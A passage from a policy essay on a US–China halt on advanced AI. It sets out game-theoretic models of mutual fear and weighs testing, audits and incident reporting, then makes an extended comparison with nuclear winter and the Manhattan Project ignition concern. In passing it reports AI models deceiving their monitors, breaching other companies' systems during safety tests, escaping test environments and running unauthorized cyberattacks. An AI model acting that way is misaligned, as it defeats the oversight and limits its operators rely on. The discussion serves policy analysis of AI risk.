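| 50% | About 4% | Break the halt |

Even mild suspicion can lead the government to break the halt. It does so if it thinks the company would issue a warning about even one in five safe systems. A warning is more believable when the company gives something up to act on it. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. That delay is better evidence of fear than a speech, although a sceptic could answer that the company was only protecting its trade secrets.

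Companies have strong reasons to reassure people too. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and it has since sold shares to the public. Bove notes that open hostility with the administration, or the threat that officials might switch off its models, could have hindered the listing. Customers also want to hear that a product is safe. Officials can therefore dismiss an unwelcome warning as marketing or an unwelcome reassurance as an effort to protect the share price.

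A government with enough experts of its own could ignore the motives and examine the evidence. But laboratories pay AI researchers far more than governments can, and officials depend on the companies for access and often for expertise. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised to assign teams of its researchers to ensure that its models did not conflict with government priorities. That help may be valuable, but the government then relies partly on a company's employees to check the company's estimate.

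### Early access and outside auditors

The simplest remedy is to let officials test a model before its release. President Trump's executive order of 2 June asked for about a month of early access, down from 90 days in a draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Developers take part voluntarily, at least formally. NYU Stern notes that the order rules out mandatory licensing but provides for a government benchmark to determine when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Such a benchmark could help with a conditional halt, because the laboratory and the government would be arguing about the same measurement.

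But pre-release testing helps only with models that a company intends to release. Mills reports that people inside and outside the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Such a model would never undergo this testing, even though it might be the most dangerous one in the country. Other models would undergo it only after training and some internal use, which could be too late.

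LawAI, a legal research group, has proposals that better fit this problem. Mackenzie Arnold, its managing director for US law and policy, wants mandatory incident reports, the power to investigate serious incidents and a clearer view of how companies use models internally. Companies already report some incidents voluntarily, but Arnold considers this insufficient. Nolan notes that Meta was the third major laboratory, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety tests.

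Outside auditors could also help. AI companies made voluntary commitments about their internal safety in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. According to the Reuters story *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start work a month before they have standards to apply.

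An auditor could check whether a company's report to the government matches its internal test results, which would make both its warnings and its reassurances more credible. But the companies hire the auditors, and an auditor that wants to keep its client may be reluctant to deliver bad news, a familiar problem in financial auditing. Audits can reduce disagreement that comes from hidden evidence, but no auditor can work out from a company's records how hard it will be to control stronger systems that do not exist yet, so laboratories and governments may still disagree about what the evidence implies for them.

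Agreement on the risk also does not guarantee that a government will keep the halt. If a worried government adopted its laboratory's estimate of 2%, the two would agree and the state would defect. A government that came to share its laboratory's fear might also defect if the same briefing persuaded it that the system was more valuable than it had thought. Suppose the briefing raises the government's estimate of the risk from 2% to 20%, but also triples the value it puts on victory, from 10 to 30. Its break-even risk rises to 25%. It now expects to gain 24 and lose 18 by defecting, so it breaks the halt despite its higher estimate of the risk.

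### Each state must believe that the other is afraid

Two states that both fear losing control may still race if neither knows that the other is afraid. In Papenhausen's game, where each state considers ruin nine times as bad as victory is good, a government that estimates the risk at 20% keeps the halt only if it is at least 44% confident that its rival is complying. A rival that estimates the risk at below 10% will defect, so the government has to judge how worried its rival is.

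Suppose both governments put the risk at 20%, but each thinks there is only a 40% chance that the other rates it above 10%. Neither can then be more than 40% confident that the other will comply, so both defect. Each has an expected loss of 18, although both would have kept the halt and lost nothing if they had known each other's estimates.

Knowing that the rival is afraid may not be enough either, because a frightened rival will still defect if it thinks its opponent is unafraid. Suppose a government is 60% sure that its rival fears the risk, and 60% sure that a fearful rival would trust it to comply. It is then only 36% confident that the rival will comply (60% of 60%), which is too low to keep it from defecting at a 20% risk. At a 30% risk it would need only 26% confidence and would comply, so greater fear can make up for some of the missing trust.

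The two governments need common knowledge of the danger, meaning that each knows the danger, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Abraham and colleagues conclude that states will keep an incentive to accelerate until they have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. But in their model, both countries have the same information and perceptions, and they leave differing perceptions to later work. Roussel and colleagues likewise treat the harm from a catastrophe as an objective quantity. They conjecture that different beliefs about that harm, and what each state can find out about the other's beliefs, would affect whether a moratorium is rational.

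The gap between laboratories and governments makes it harder to predict what a rival will do. Chinese analysts can see that the head of a leading American laboratory estimates the risk at 25% and that the American president has used the word "hoax", and they have to guess which view will matter when the halt is under strain. American analysts can read the *Qiushi* essay without knowing whether the Chinese leadership agrees with it. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that after the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Both statements are encouraging, but they were easy to make.

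A state in this game also has a reason to profess fear that it does not feel. At a 20% risk, its rival's compliance is worth 26 to the state if the state also complies, and 8 if the state defects. The state therefore wants its rival to comply either way, so it gains by appearing frightened and trustworthy even if it plans to cheat. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about games like the stag hunt in 1990, and a suspicious government will recognize the incentive.

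Governments could exchange evidence instead of assurances, but evidence of danger also reveals capability. If the United States told China that one of its models had deceived its monitors, China would learn that the United States had a model able to do that. In the journal version of their paper on technology races, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) compare races in which nobody knows how capable the competitors are, in which each knows only its own capability, and in which everyone knows everyone's. Revealing capabilities can reduce the danger if the competitors discover they are far apart, because the one behind may give up, but it can increase the danger if they discover they are close, because both may neglect safety to get ahead.

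That finding is a good reason to choose carefully what to disclose, but Emery-Xu, Park and Trager vary what competitors know about each other's capabilities, not about each other's fears. Disclosure could affect fear differently, since a report of a serious failure might both frighten and encourage a rival that is close behind.

Honest disclosure can also end a halt. If one government learned that its rival really put the risk at 2%, it would expect the rival to defect and would do better to defect too, losing 18 instead of 26. In that case, exchanging estimates would do harm unless it also changed the rival's mind.

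Joint tests might give both governments evidence they trust. If evaluators from both countries watched the same model evade the same controls, each government would hear the result from its own experts and know that the other had too. The government more confident about controlling AI might still say that its engineers could do better, but it could no longer dismiss the result as a rival's propaganda or a company's marketing.

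## Nuclear winter and its effect on doctrine

In the 1980s, scientists warned that a nuclear war could cool the Earth so severely that the country that started it might starve even if nobody fired back. If they were right, governments had a reason for self-deterrence, which means holding back because their own weapons would harm them. The reply makes the same kind of argument about AI. Declassified papers and reports to Congress show how the US government responded to the scientists' warning.

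### From burning cities to failed harvests

Until 1982, studies of nuclear war dealt mainly with blast, radioactive fallout and damage to the ozone layer. That year, Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that burning forests and cities would also fill the air with smoke. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, known by their initials as TTAPS, then calculated how much the smoke would cool the ground. They published their results in *Science* in December 1983, using a term Turco had coined, "nuclear winter".

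*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, describes nuclear winter as a series of steps. The heat of the explosions sets fire to buildings, fuel stores and forests. The fires give off soot, which hot air carries upwards. The soot absorbs sunlight very well, and the resulting warmth may lift it into the stratosphere. Almost no rain forms at that height to wash it out, so it can stay there for years while winds spread it around the world. Less sunlight reaches the ground, the land cools, less rain falls, and crops fail.

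The main TTAPS scenario was a 5,000-megaton war between the United States and the Soviet Union. (A megaton is the explosive energy of a million tons of TNT.) In the simulation, land temperatures fell to −20°C after about a month and stayed below average for 300 days. TTAPS also modeled attacks on cities totaling only 100 megatons, less than 1% of the combined power of the two arsenals. According to *Nuclear Winter* (1986), a review by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, TTAPS calculated that even this war could cool the surface by 20 to 40°C for months.

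Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, finished its own preliminary study in August 1983. Its scientists found their results in "qualitative accord" with those of TTAPS, according to *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (Burr 2024), a collection of declassified documents. The National Academy of Sciences followed in December 1984 with a study that the Pentagon paid for.

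| Study | Size of the war | Effect on land temperatures in the north |
|---|---|---|
| TTAPS, 1983 | 5,000 megatons | A fall to about −20°C |
| TTAPS, 1983 | 100 megatons, on cities | 20 to 40°C colder |
| Livermore, 1983 | 5,300 megatons | 5 to 10°C colder on average, up to 30°C inland |
| National Academy of Sciences, 1984 | 6,500 megatons, in summer | Probably 10 to 25°C colder |

GAO gives the Academy's result as a reduction of 50 to 77°F, which would be a larger drop than TTAPS found for the 100-megaton war. This is probably a conversion error. Temperatures of 10°C and 25°C equal 50°F and 77°F, but a drop of 10 to 25°C is a drop of 18 to 45°F. The Academy's scientists were not confident in any specific figure and offered theirs only to indicate how serious the effects might be.

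The finding mattered for strategy because it suggested that a first strike, a surprise attack meant to destroy an enemy's weapons before it can launch them, could harm the attacker even if it prevented all retaliation. TTAPS suggested that smoke from the victim's cities could drift over the attacker's own farmland. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that researchers have since called this "self-assured destruction".

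The risk of nuclear winter adds more to ordinary deterrence when retaliation is less likely. Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of causing a ruinous winter. If the attacker also sees a 95% chance of ruinous retaliation, the winter raises its total risk of ruin only from 95% to 97.5%. If it sees a 5% chance of retaliation, the winter raises the risk from 5% to 52.5%. Nuclear winter should therefore mainly restrain a state that thinks it could win.

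Such a state might still avoid producing the smoke by choosing its targets. Michael MacCracken, a climate scientist at Livermore, pointed out that attacks on missile silos in open prairie would start few fires. But many military targets stand close to towns and forests.

### Sagan's proposals

Sagan set out the policy implications in *Parade* magazine and *Foreign Affairs*. According to Scouras and colleagues, he wanted new treaties on the power and targeting of weapons, changes to first-strike policy and less reliance on missile defence. Above all, he wanted the world's arsenals cut below the number of warheads that could cause a nuclear winter, which he put at 500 to 2,000. The United States and the Soviet Union had about 50,000, so he was asking for a cut of at least 96%.

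Sagan did not rely on self-deterrence. He wrote that he would "far rather have a world in which the climatic catastrophe cannot happen", whatever happened to leaders, institutions and machines. Self-deterrence could fail if a leader disbelieved the science or a false alarm started a war that nobody wanted. The equivalent position on AI is to use the shared danger as a reason to sign a halt, but to rely on inspections and chip limits to maintain it.

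Most of the scientists GAO consulted doubted that a simple threshold existed, because the cooling depends on what burns as well as on how many weapons explode. A precise threshold could also have helped an aggressor. GAO describes a scenario in which one side attacks just below the threshold, betting that the victim will not fire back for fear of crossing it. In the climate experiments described earlier, a known threshold helped people cooperate, but those players could not use it against each other.

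### What the US government did

The Pentagon's own specialists had overlooked the smoke from fires that nuclear strikes would start. The defence secretary's adviser on nuclear weapons said that the department and scientists in general "ought to be a bit chagrined" about this. The Defense Nuclear Agency, which studied the effects of nuclear weapons for the Pentagon, was at first reluctant to pay for a large research programme. By February 1984, its officials were briefing others on a "serious potential for severe consequences", with very large uncertainties.

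The Pentagon's spending on nuclear winter rose from $400,000 in fiscal year 1983 to a planned $2.5 million in 1986. Livermore divided its programme into six tasks, including war scenarios, the ignition of fires and the behaviour of smoke. In May 1985, MacCracken reported that three-dimensional climate models showed sharp cooling in several regions but not the long deep freeze that TTAPS had predicted. He thought much more work was needed to tell whether substantial cooling was likely or only a remote possibility.

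The Defense Nuclear Agency also commissioned *Implications of the nuclear winter thesis*, which Palomar Corp. delivered in 1985. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*, Palomar found that American planners did not consider how much smoke and dust an attack on a given target would create. It warned that the threat of a limited nuclear strike might lose credibility if the strike could endanger the United States "even if no nuclear weapons exploded on U.S. territory". Fear of a long winter might also make leaders less willing to strike first.

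But the consultants saw that the same fear could also change strategy for the worse. An attack on the enemy's command centres might become more attractive, because it needs far fewer warheads than an attack on its missiles and makes less smoke. If only a very large war could cause a nuclear winter, planners could largely ignore the risk of one, since such a war would already have destroyed so much. The Pentagon said the report was not official policy.

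Congress had ordered the defence secretary to evaluate what nuclear winter meant for American weapons, targeting, arms control and civil defence. Weinberger (1985) responded that March with a 17-page report, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*. He accepted that a major nuclear war could cool at least the northern mid-latitudes, but wrote that nobody could predict by how much or for how long, "even in gross terms". As an example, he cited a Pentagon-funded study of 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities, which found that wildfires would produce 30 to almost 300 times less smoke than TTAPS had assumed, depending on the season.

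Weinberger then argued that existing policy was "fundamentally sound" because it already reduced the danger.

- **Deterrence.** The best way to avoid a nuclear winter was to prevent nuclear war, so the United States had to keep a strong deterrent. Weinberger rejected the suggestion that fear of the climate would restrain the Soviet Union by itself. The effects might not follow from every kind of attack, and no one could know what Soviet leaders would believe in a crisis.
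- **Modernization.** More accurate weapons could destroy the same targets with smaller explosions and fewer fires. Better-protected command systems would reduce the pressure to fire everything at once.
- **Missile defence.** President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative was a research programme on destroying missiles in flight. Weinberger wrote that even one layer of such a defence might do more to protect the atmosphere than any cuts the Soviet Union was likely to accept soon.

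His point about deterrence is a fair warning to supporters of an AI halt that a government should not do without inspections in the hope that its rival fears its own technology. His other two points suit his argument but are not very convincing. The Palomar consultants noted that smoke and dust could blind a missile defence's sensors. They also thought that a defence could make a nuclear winter more likely if the attacked country answered with a massive strike.

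Arms control would not have met Sagan's target either. Weinberger cited an American proposal to limit each side to 5,000 ballistic-missile warheads. The combined total of 10,000 was five times Sagan's upper estimate of the threshold, not counting bombs carried by aircraft. Weinberger acknowledged that the cuts achievable in the near term would probably not make a full-scale war much less destructive.

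Senator William Cohen, the request's main Senate sponsor, doubted that anyone could have made the evaluation he wanted in 17 pages. George Keyworth, the White House science adviser, called the report "mostly mush". Congress asked for another report, which key senators also found inadequate.

GAO called nuclear winter "a plausible theory with numerous uncertainties" and recommended no particular policy. Its interviews are the best evidence of what was happening inside the Pentagon. An official on the Joint Chiefs' planning staff told GAO that nuclear winter had led to no new guidance and that none was planned. The official also said planners counted only the damage from the immediate blast when they assessed an attack. The White House science office complained that GAO gave the theory more validity than it deserved merely by discussing its implications for policy.

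Reagan sounded more receptive than his administration. In February 1984 he told the British opposition leader Neil Kinnock that nuclear winter was "theoretically possible". A year later, he mentioned the famines that followed Tambora's eruption and asked what a whole nuclear exchange would do if one volcano could cause such famines. He also used nuclear winter to justify his missile defence programme.

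### What changed and what did not

American weapons did become less likely to start enormous fires, but not in response to research on nuclear winter. Weinberger wrote that over about 20 years, the number of weapons had fallen by some 30% and their total explosive power by nearly three-quarters. The military was also retiring the Titan, an old missile whose use might have created a greater climatic risk than its replacement. Weinberger acknowledged that these policies predated the climate research.

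According to Burr, planners did not seriously try to reduce the number of weapons in American war plans until the late 1980s. The superpowers' arsenals shrank greatly as the Cold War ended. Some scientists have given the idea of nuclear winter part of the credit, but Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that it had a significant effect on these decisions. Better relations between the superpowers are enough to explain most of the cuts.

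The prospect of nuclear winter may still have strengthened a reluctance that leaders already felt. This would be hard to find in documents, because a president could become less willing to use nuclear weapons without changing any plan. The evidence rules out a large, official change in American doctrine, but not a private influence on the people who would have given the order.

Ross reports that a 2023 National Academies review found that the Pentagon's assessments still left out long-term effects and covered only the "prompt military effects" of nuclear explosions, such as blast and local fallout.

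### The Soviet Union and Gorbachev

The official Soviet position was that scientists had proved nuclear winter and that it would be disastrous for all humanity. American analysts doubted the research behind it. In a secret assessment from December 1984, which Burr summarizes, they wrote that Soviet scientists mostly repeated foreign work, and that the fastest Soviet scientific computer ran at less than a tenth of the effective speed of an American Cray. They expected no changes to Soviet weapons programmes and thought Moscow valued the subject mainly for propaganda.

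The analysts were more careful about what Soviet leaders believed. They wrote that the leaders' "private, personal perceptions" were not known, according to The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), an archive page that reproduces part of the assessment. They added that if Moscow came to see the danger as both credible and profound, the belief could seriously contradict its military doctrine. American officials would have the same difficulty judging whether a Chinese warning about AI was sincere.

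Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, the month of Weinberger's report. Ross writes that Gorbachev took nuclear winter far more seriously than the Reagan administration did. In 2000, Gorbachev told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard that the models made by Russian and American scientists had been a great stimulus to act. This is a good reason to think the warning reached him, but weak evidence that it changed what he did. He was speaking some 15 years later, when he risked nothing by saying so, and he had other strong reasons to end the arms race, including its burden on the Soviet economy.

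If the claim is true, it suggests that a warning of self-harm may work best on a leader who already wants to change course. Gorbachev could use the nuclear winter warning to support cuts he favoured for other reasons, while Weinberger could fit it into a military programme he already supported.

### Why the warning had so little effect

There was real uncertainty about how a nuclear war would affect the climate. TTAPS had used a one-dimensional model, which represents only changes with height. The model could not include the oceans' warming effect on nearby land, and it spread the smoke evenly over the hemisphere from the start. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that neither months of freezing temperatures nor the absence of any lasting effect could be ruled out given existing knowledge.

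That conclusion gave officials a reason to do research, but it did not justify leaving target plans unchanged in the meantime. Officials who waited for proof were in effect treating an unproved risk as zero. A government that thinks a severe winter and no winter are about equally likely is accepting a 50% chance of disaster, five times the 10% break-even risk in the AI examples.

They also did little to reduce the uncertainty. An interagency committee considered spending $50 million on research over five years, but the agencies cut this to a few million dollars of new money, with no commitment beyond the first year. RAND's *Nuclear winter*, a paper on American and Soviet strategy, predicted that further study would bring both confirmations and contradictions and might not settle the matter.

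The best-known contradiction came in 1986, when Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research published a reappraisal in *Foreign Affairs*. Their three-dimensional model predicted milder and shorter cooling, closer to a "nuclear fall" than a nuclear winter. They considered human extinction from the cold extremely unlikely but thought damage to farming could still be very serious. A government unwilling to destroy its own harvest therefore had nearly as much reason for self-deterrence in a nuclear fall as in a nuclear winter.

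In 1988, however, a US interagency committee reviewed a large international study of the effects on farming and found that the study had, if anything, understated the damage to food supplies. In a 1990 update, TTAPS considered their basic physics confirmed. By then, interest in nuclear war was fading.

Many people also suspected the scientists' motives. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) called the prediction the latest episode in the "political misuse of science". Edward Teller, the physicist who helped found Livermore, called Sagan a "propagandizer", although he accepted that nobody had ruled out nuclear winter. Sagan had invited some of this suspicion by publishing a far-reaching disarmament programme alongside a new and uncertain finding.

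Nearly everyone used nuclear winter to support what they already wanted. Sagan used it to argue for disarmament, Reagan for missile defence, Weinberger for deterrence and new weapons, and Soviet officials against American plans for limited nuclear war. People could use a report of dangerous AI behaviour the same way. Advocates of a halt would present it as a reason to stop, and advocates of racing as a reason for the most careful country to develop advanced AI first.

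Ross argues that disagreements among the scientists have generally followed their institutions' interests, because the weapons laboratories benefit from a more aggressive nuclear posture. This is only partly right, since Livermore's own 1983 study broadly agreed with TTAPS even though the laboratory designed nuclear weapons. It is fair to ask who funds a study, but a study's funding doesn't show whether it is wrong.

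The planners' methods were another obstacle, and probably the most instructive one for AI. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Stanford scholar Lynn Eden asked why the US military had measured blast damage in great detail for decades but left fire out of its calculations, although fire often destroys a larger area. She argues that organizations build expertise around the problems they have chosen to solve. American planners inherited from the bombing campaigns of the Second World War an interest in destroying particular buildings by blast. They funded research that made blast predictable, and then considered fire too unpredictable to include.

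The physicist Harold Brode tried to correct this. He argued that fire had done much more damage than blast at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that planners who ignored it might use much larger attacks than they needed. By the late 1980s, he had models of fire damage ready for use in target planning. According to Burr, military officials declined them partly to save money, but mainly because they could reach the required level of damage without counting fire.

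A planner whose task is to destroy a factory has no reason to count damage beyond that. But if the calculation omits fire, it also omits smoke and any resulting harm to the planner's own country, so planners can overlook nuclear winter without anyone having dismissed it. The planner may also assign several weapons where one would do, which makes the fires larger.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 has a similar gap, since it measures speed and usage but not how often systems act against their operators' intentions. If Eden is right, better warnings alone will not close this gap, and someone will also have to add loss of control to the measures used to judge officials.

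### The science today

Research on nuclear winter revived in 2007 with studies of a war between India and Pakistan. The first estimated that the Earth would cool by an average of about 1.25°C for years. A related study used a modern climate model to re-examine a war between the United States and Russia. It found that 150 million tonnes of smoke would cool the Earth by 7 to 8°C and reduce rain and snow by 45%.

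In 2018, scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory used the same India–Pakistan scenario and climate model as an earlier university team, but found no nuclear winter. The earlier team had found cooling that reached 1.6°C after five years. The two teams disagreed about the fires, especially how much material would burn and whether the fires would grow into firestorms, which can carry soot into the stratosphere. A Livermore study in 2020 found more cooling than Los Alamos had, but the cooling didn't last as long as the university team had found.

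Congress then ordered a new review. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, published by the National Academies in June 2025, proposed four scenarios for future research, ranging from a single explosion to a war with 2,000 warheads. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not predict the results of any scenario. It found relatively large uncertainties about the fires and their smoke, and about how people and economies would respond. Uncertainty also accumulates at each step from the explosion to its effect on harvests. According to Ross, researchers largely agree that a great deal of soot high in the atmosphere would cause substantial cooling, but not on whether that much soot would reach that height.

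In December 2024, the UN General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel that will report in 2027 on the physical and social effects of nuclear war, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The UN last produced a comparable study in 1988. The panel has 21 members in seven working groups, Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* reports.

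Only France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against the panel, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*. China voted in favour, and the United States, India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea abstained. So eight of the nine nuclear-armed states did not support an official study of what nuclear weapons might do to their own people. The vote suggests that the leading AI states may not want a joint study of loss of control, though one would be useful for an AI halt.

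Brian Toon, one of the five TTAPS scientists, still thinks the danger could be enormous. In the abstract of an October 2026 lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter*, he estimates that environmental change and social breakdown could kill ten times as many people as the explosions. He and the weapons laboratories still disagree about some of the points they disputed more than 40 years ago.

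### How far the comparison with AI holds

Nuclear winter is a form of blowback, because it happens only after somebody uses the weapons. Missiles can deter an enemy without being launched, so a government that fully believed in nuclear winter could resolve never to strike first and still want to keep them. It would then be exposed to this danger only through an accident, an unauthorized launch or a failure of deterrence. Loss of control can begin while a state is still developing its AI, so it bears directly on the decision to build. The nuclear powers' decision to keep their arsenals is therefore weak evidence that they would ignore the danger from AI.

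Retaliation also made nuclear winter less important than an equivalent danger from AI could be, because each superpower already expected the other to destroy it in a full-scale war. Scouras and colleagues suggest that even worse consequences may add little to such a calculation. A state that secretly breaks an AI halt may expect no retaliation, so the danger from its own system could be its main reason not to break the halt.

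Governments also had a reason to hide any fear of nuclear winter. Scouras and colleagues note that publicizing the danger could make the United States appear afraid to use its weapons, which would weaken its threats. Jeremiah Gertler of RAND wrote in 1985 that America's NATO allies would also have more reason to doubt that it would defend them with nuclear weapons. Under an AI halt, a state gains by appearing afraid of its own systems, so officials may speak more openly about loss of control than they did about nuclear winter.

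Gertler also saw that the warning could favour whichever side ignored it. A government that thought it could fight and win a nuclear war would be less restrained than a rival that believed in nuclear winter. This problem of the most optimistic state is probably worse for AI, since one optimistic government could ruin everybody without starting a war.

Scientists can study nuclear winter with known physics, and they can measure in a laboratory how soot absorbs sunlight. No equation predicts what a more capable AI will do, so a state that demands firm proof before it restrains itself is even less likely to get that proof for AI. But known physics has not produced agreement about nuclear winter, because the outcome depends on fires that nobody can safely test. The reply would be hard to defend if it required governments to agree on an exact probability.

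Loss of control over AI can be preceded by more direct warnings than nuclear winter can. Volcanoes and forest fires provide evidence about parts of a nuclear winter, but no one can observe a small nuclear winter before a large one. AI systems have already broken out of test environments and carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. These incidents involve earlier versions of the same technology, happen inside the institutions that must decide whether to continue, and can recur often enough for officials to notice a trend. But they are only partial warnings, and an owner who contains such an incident can become overconfident.

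The two cases may be most alike in that states respond sensibly to the danger without giving up the weapon. Faced with evidence that their own weapons could harm them, American officials and consultants suggested reducing the harm with smaller warheads, warheads that explode underground, and targets away from cities. GAO reported a concern that nuclear winter could fuel an arms race of this kind. An AI developer would likewise prefer a more controllable system to no system, so progress in alignment can make defecting from a halt more attractive.

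### The risk in the first test

An older nuclear scare resembles the AI case more closely than nuclear winter does, because the danger lay in building and testing the weapon. Early in the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, Teller suggested that the heat of an explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse together. If fusion released heat faster than the air lost it, the reaction would spread around the planet. The first test would then have destroyed the United States along with every other country, even without a war.

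Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago, heard about this danger in 1942. He later said of it that Nazi rule would be better than risking the end of humanity, a remark Katzke and Futerman quote. In an interview published in 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had set a limit of about three chances in a million, above which the project would not have gone ahead. By the break-even formula, that limit fits someone who considers ruin about 333,000 times as bad as victory is good, compared with nine times in the AI examples.

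The limit may never have played a part in the decision. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical physicists, said later that ignition had never been a real possibility. In *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller calculated that at any temperature a bomb might produce, air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. They still recommended further work, because the problem was complicated and the experimental evidence was thin.

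The episode shows that people racing to build a weapon can take a danger to themselves seriously enough to check it. It's unclear whether the physicists would have stopped, because their calculation gave them no reason to. If they had found a 5% risk while they still feared a German bomb, Compton's principle would have required them to give up the project, but his superiors in Washington might not have agreed.

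Because the physicists considered every temperature a bomb might reach, their result also covered later and larger bombs. When evaluators show that one AI model stays under control, they learn much less about its successor, so they have to repeat the check for each new system while its developers wait to continue.
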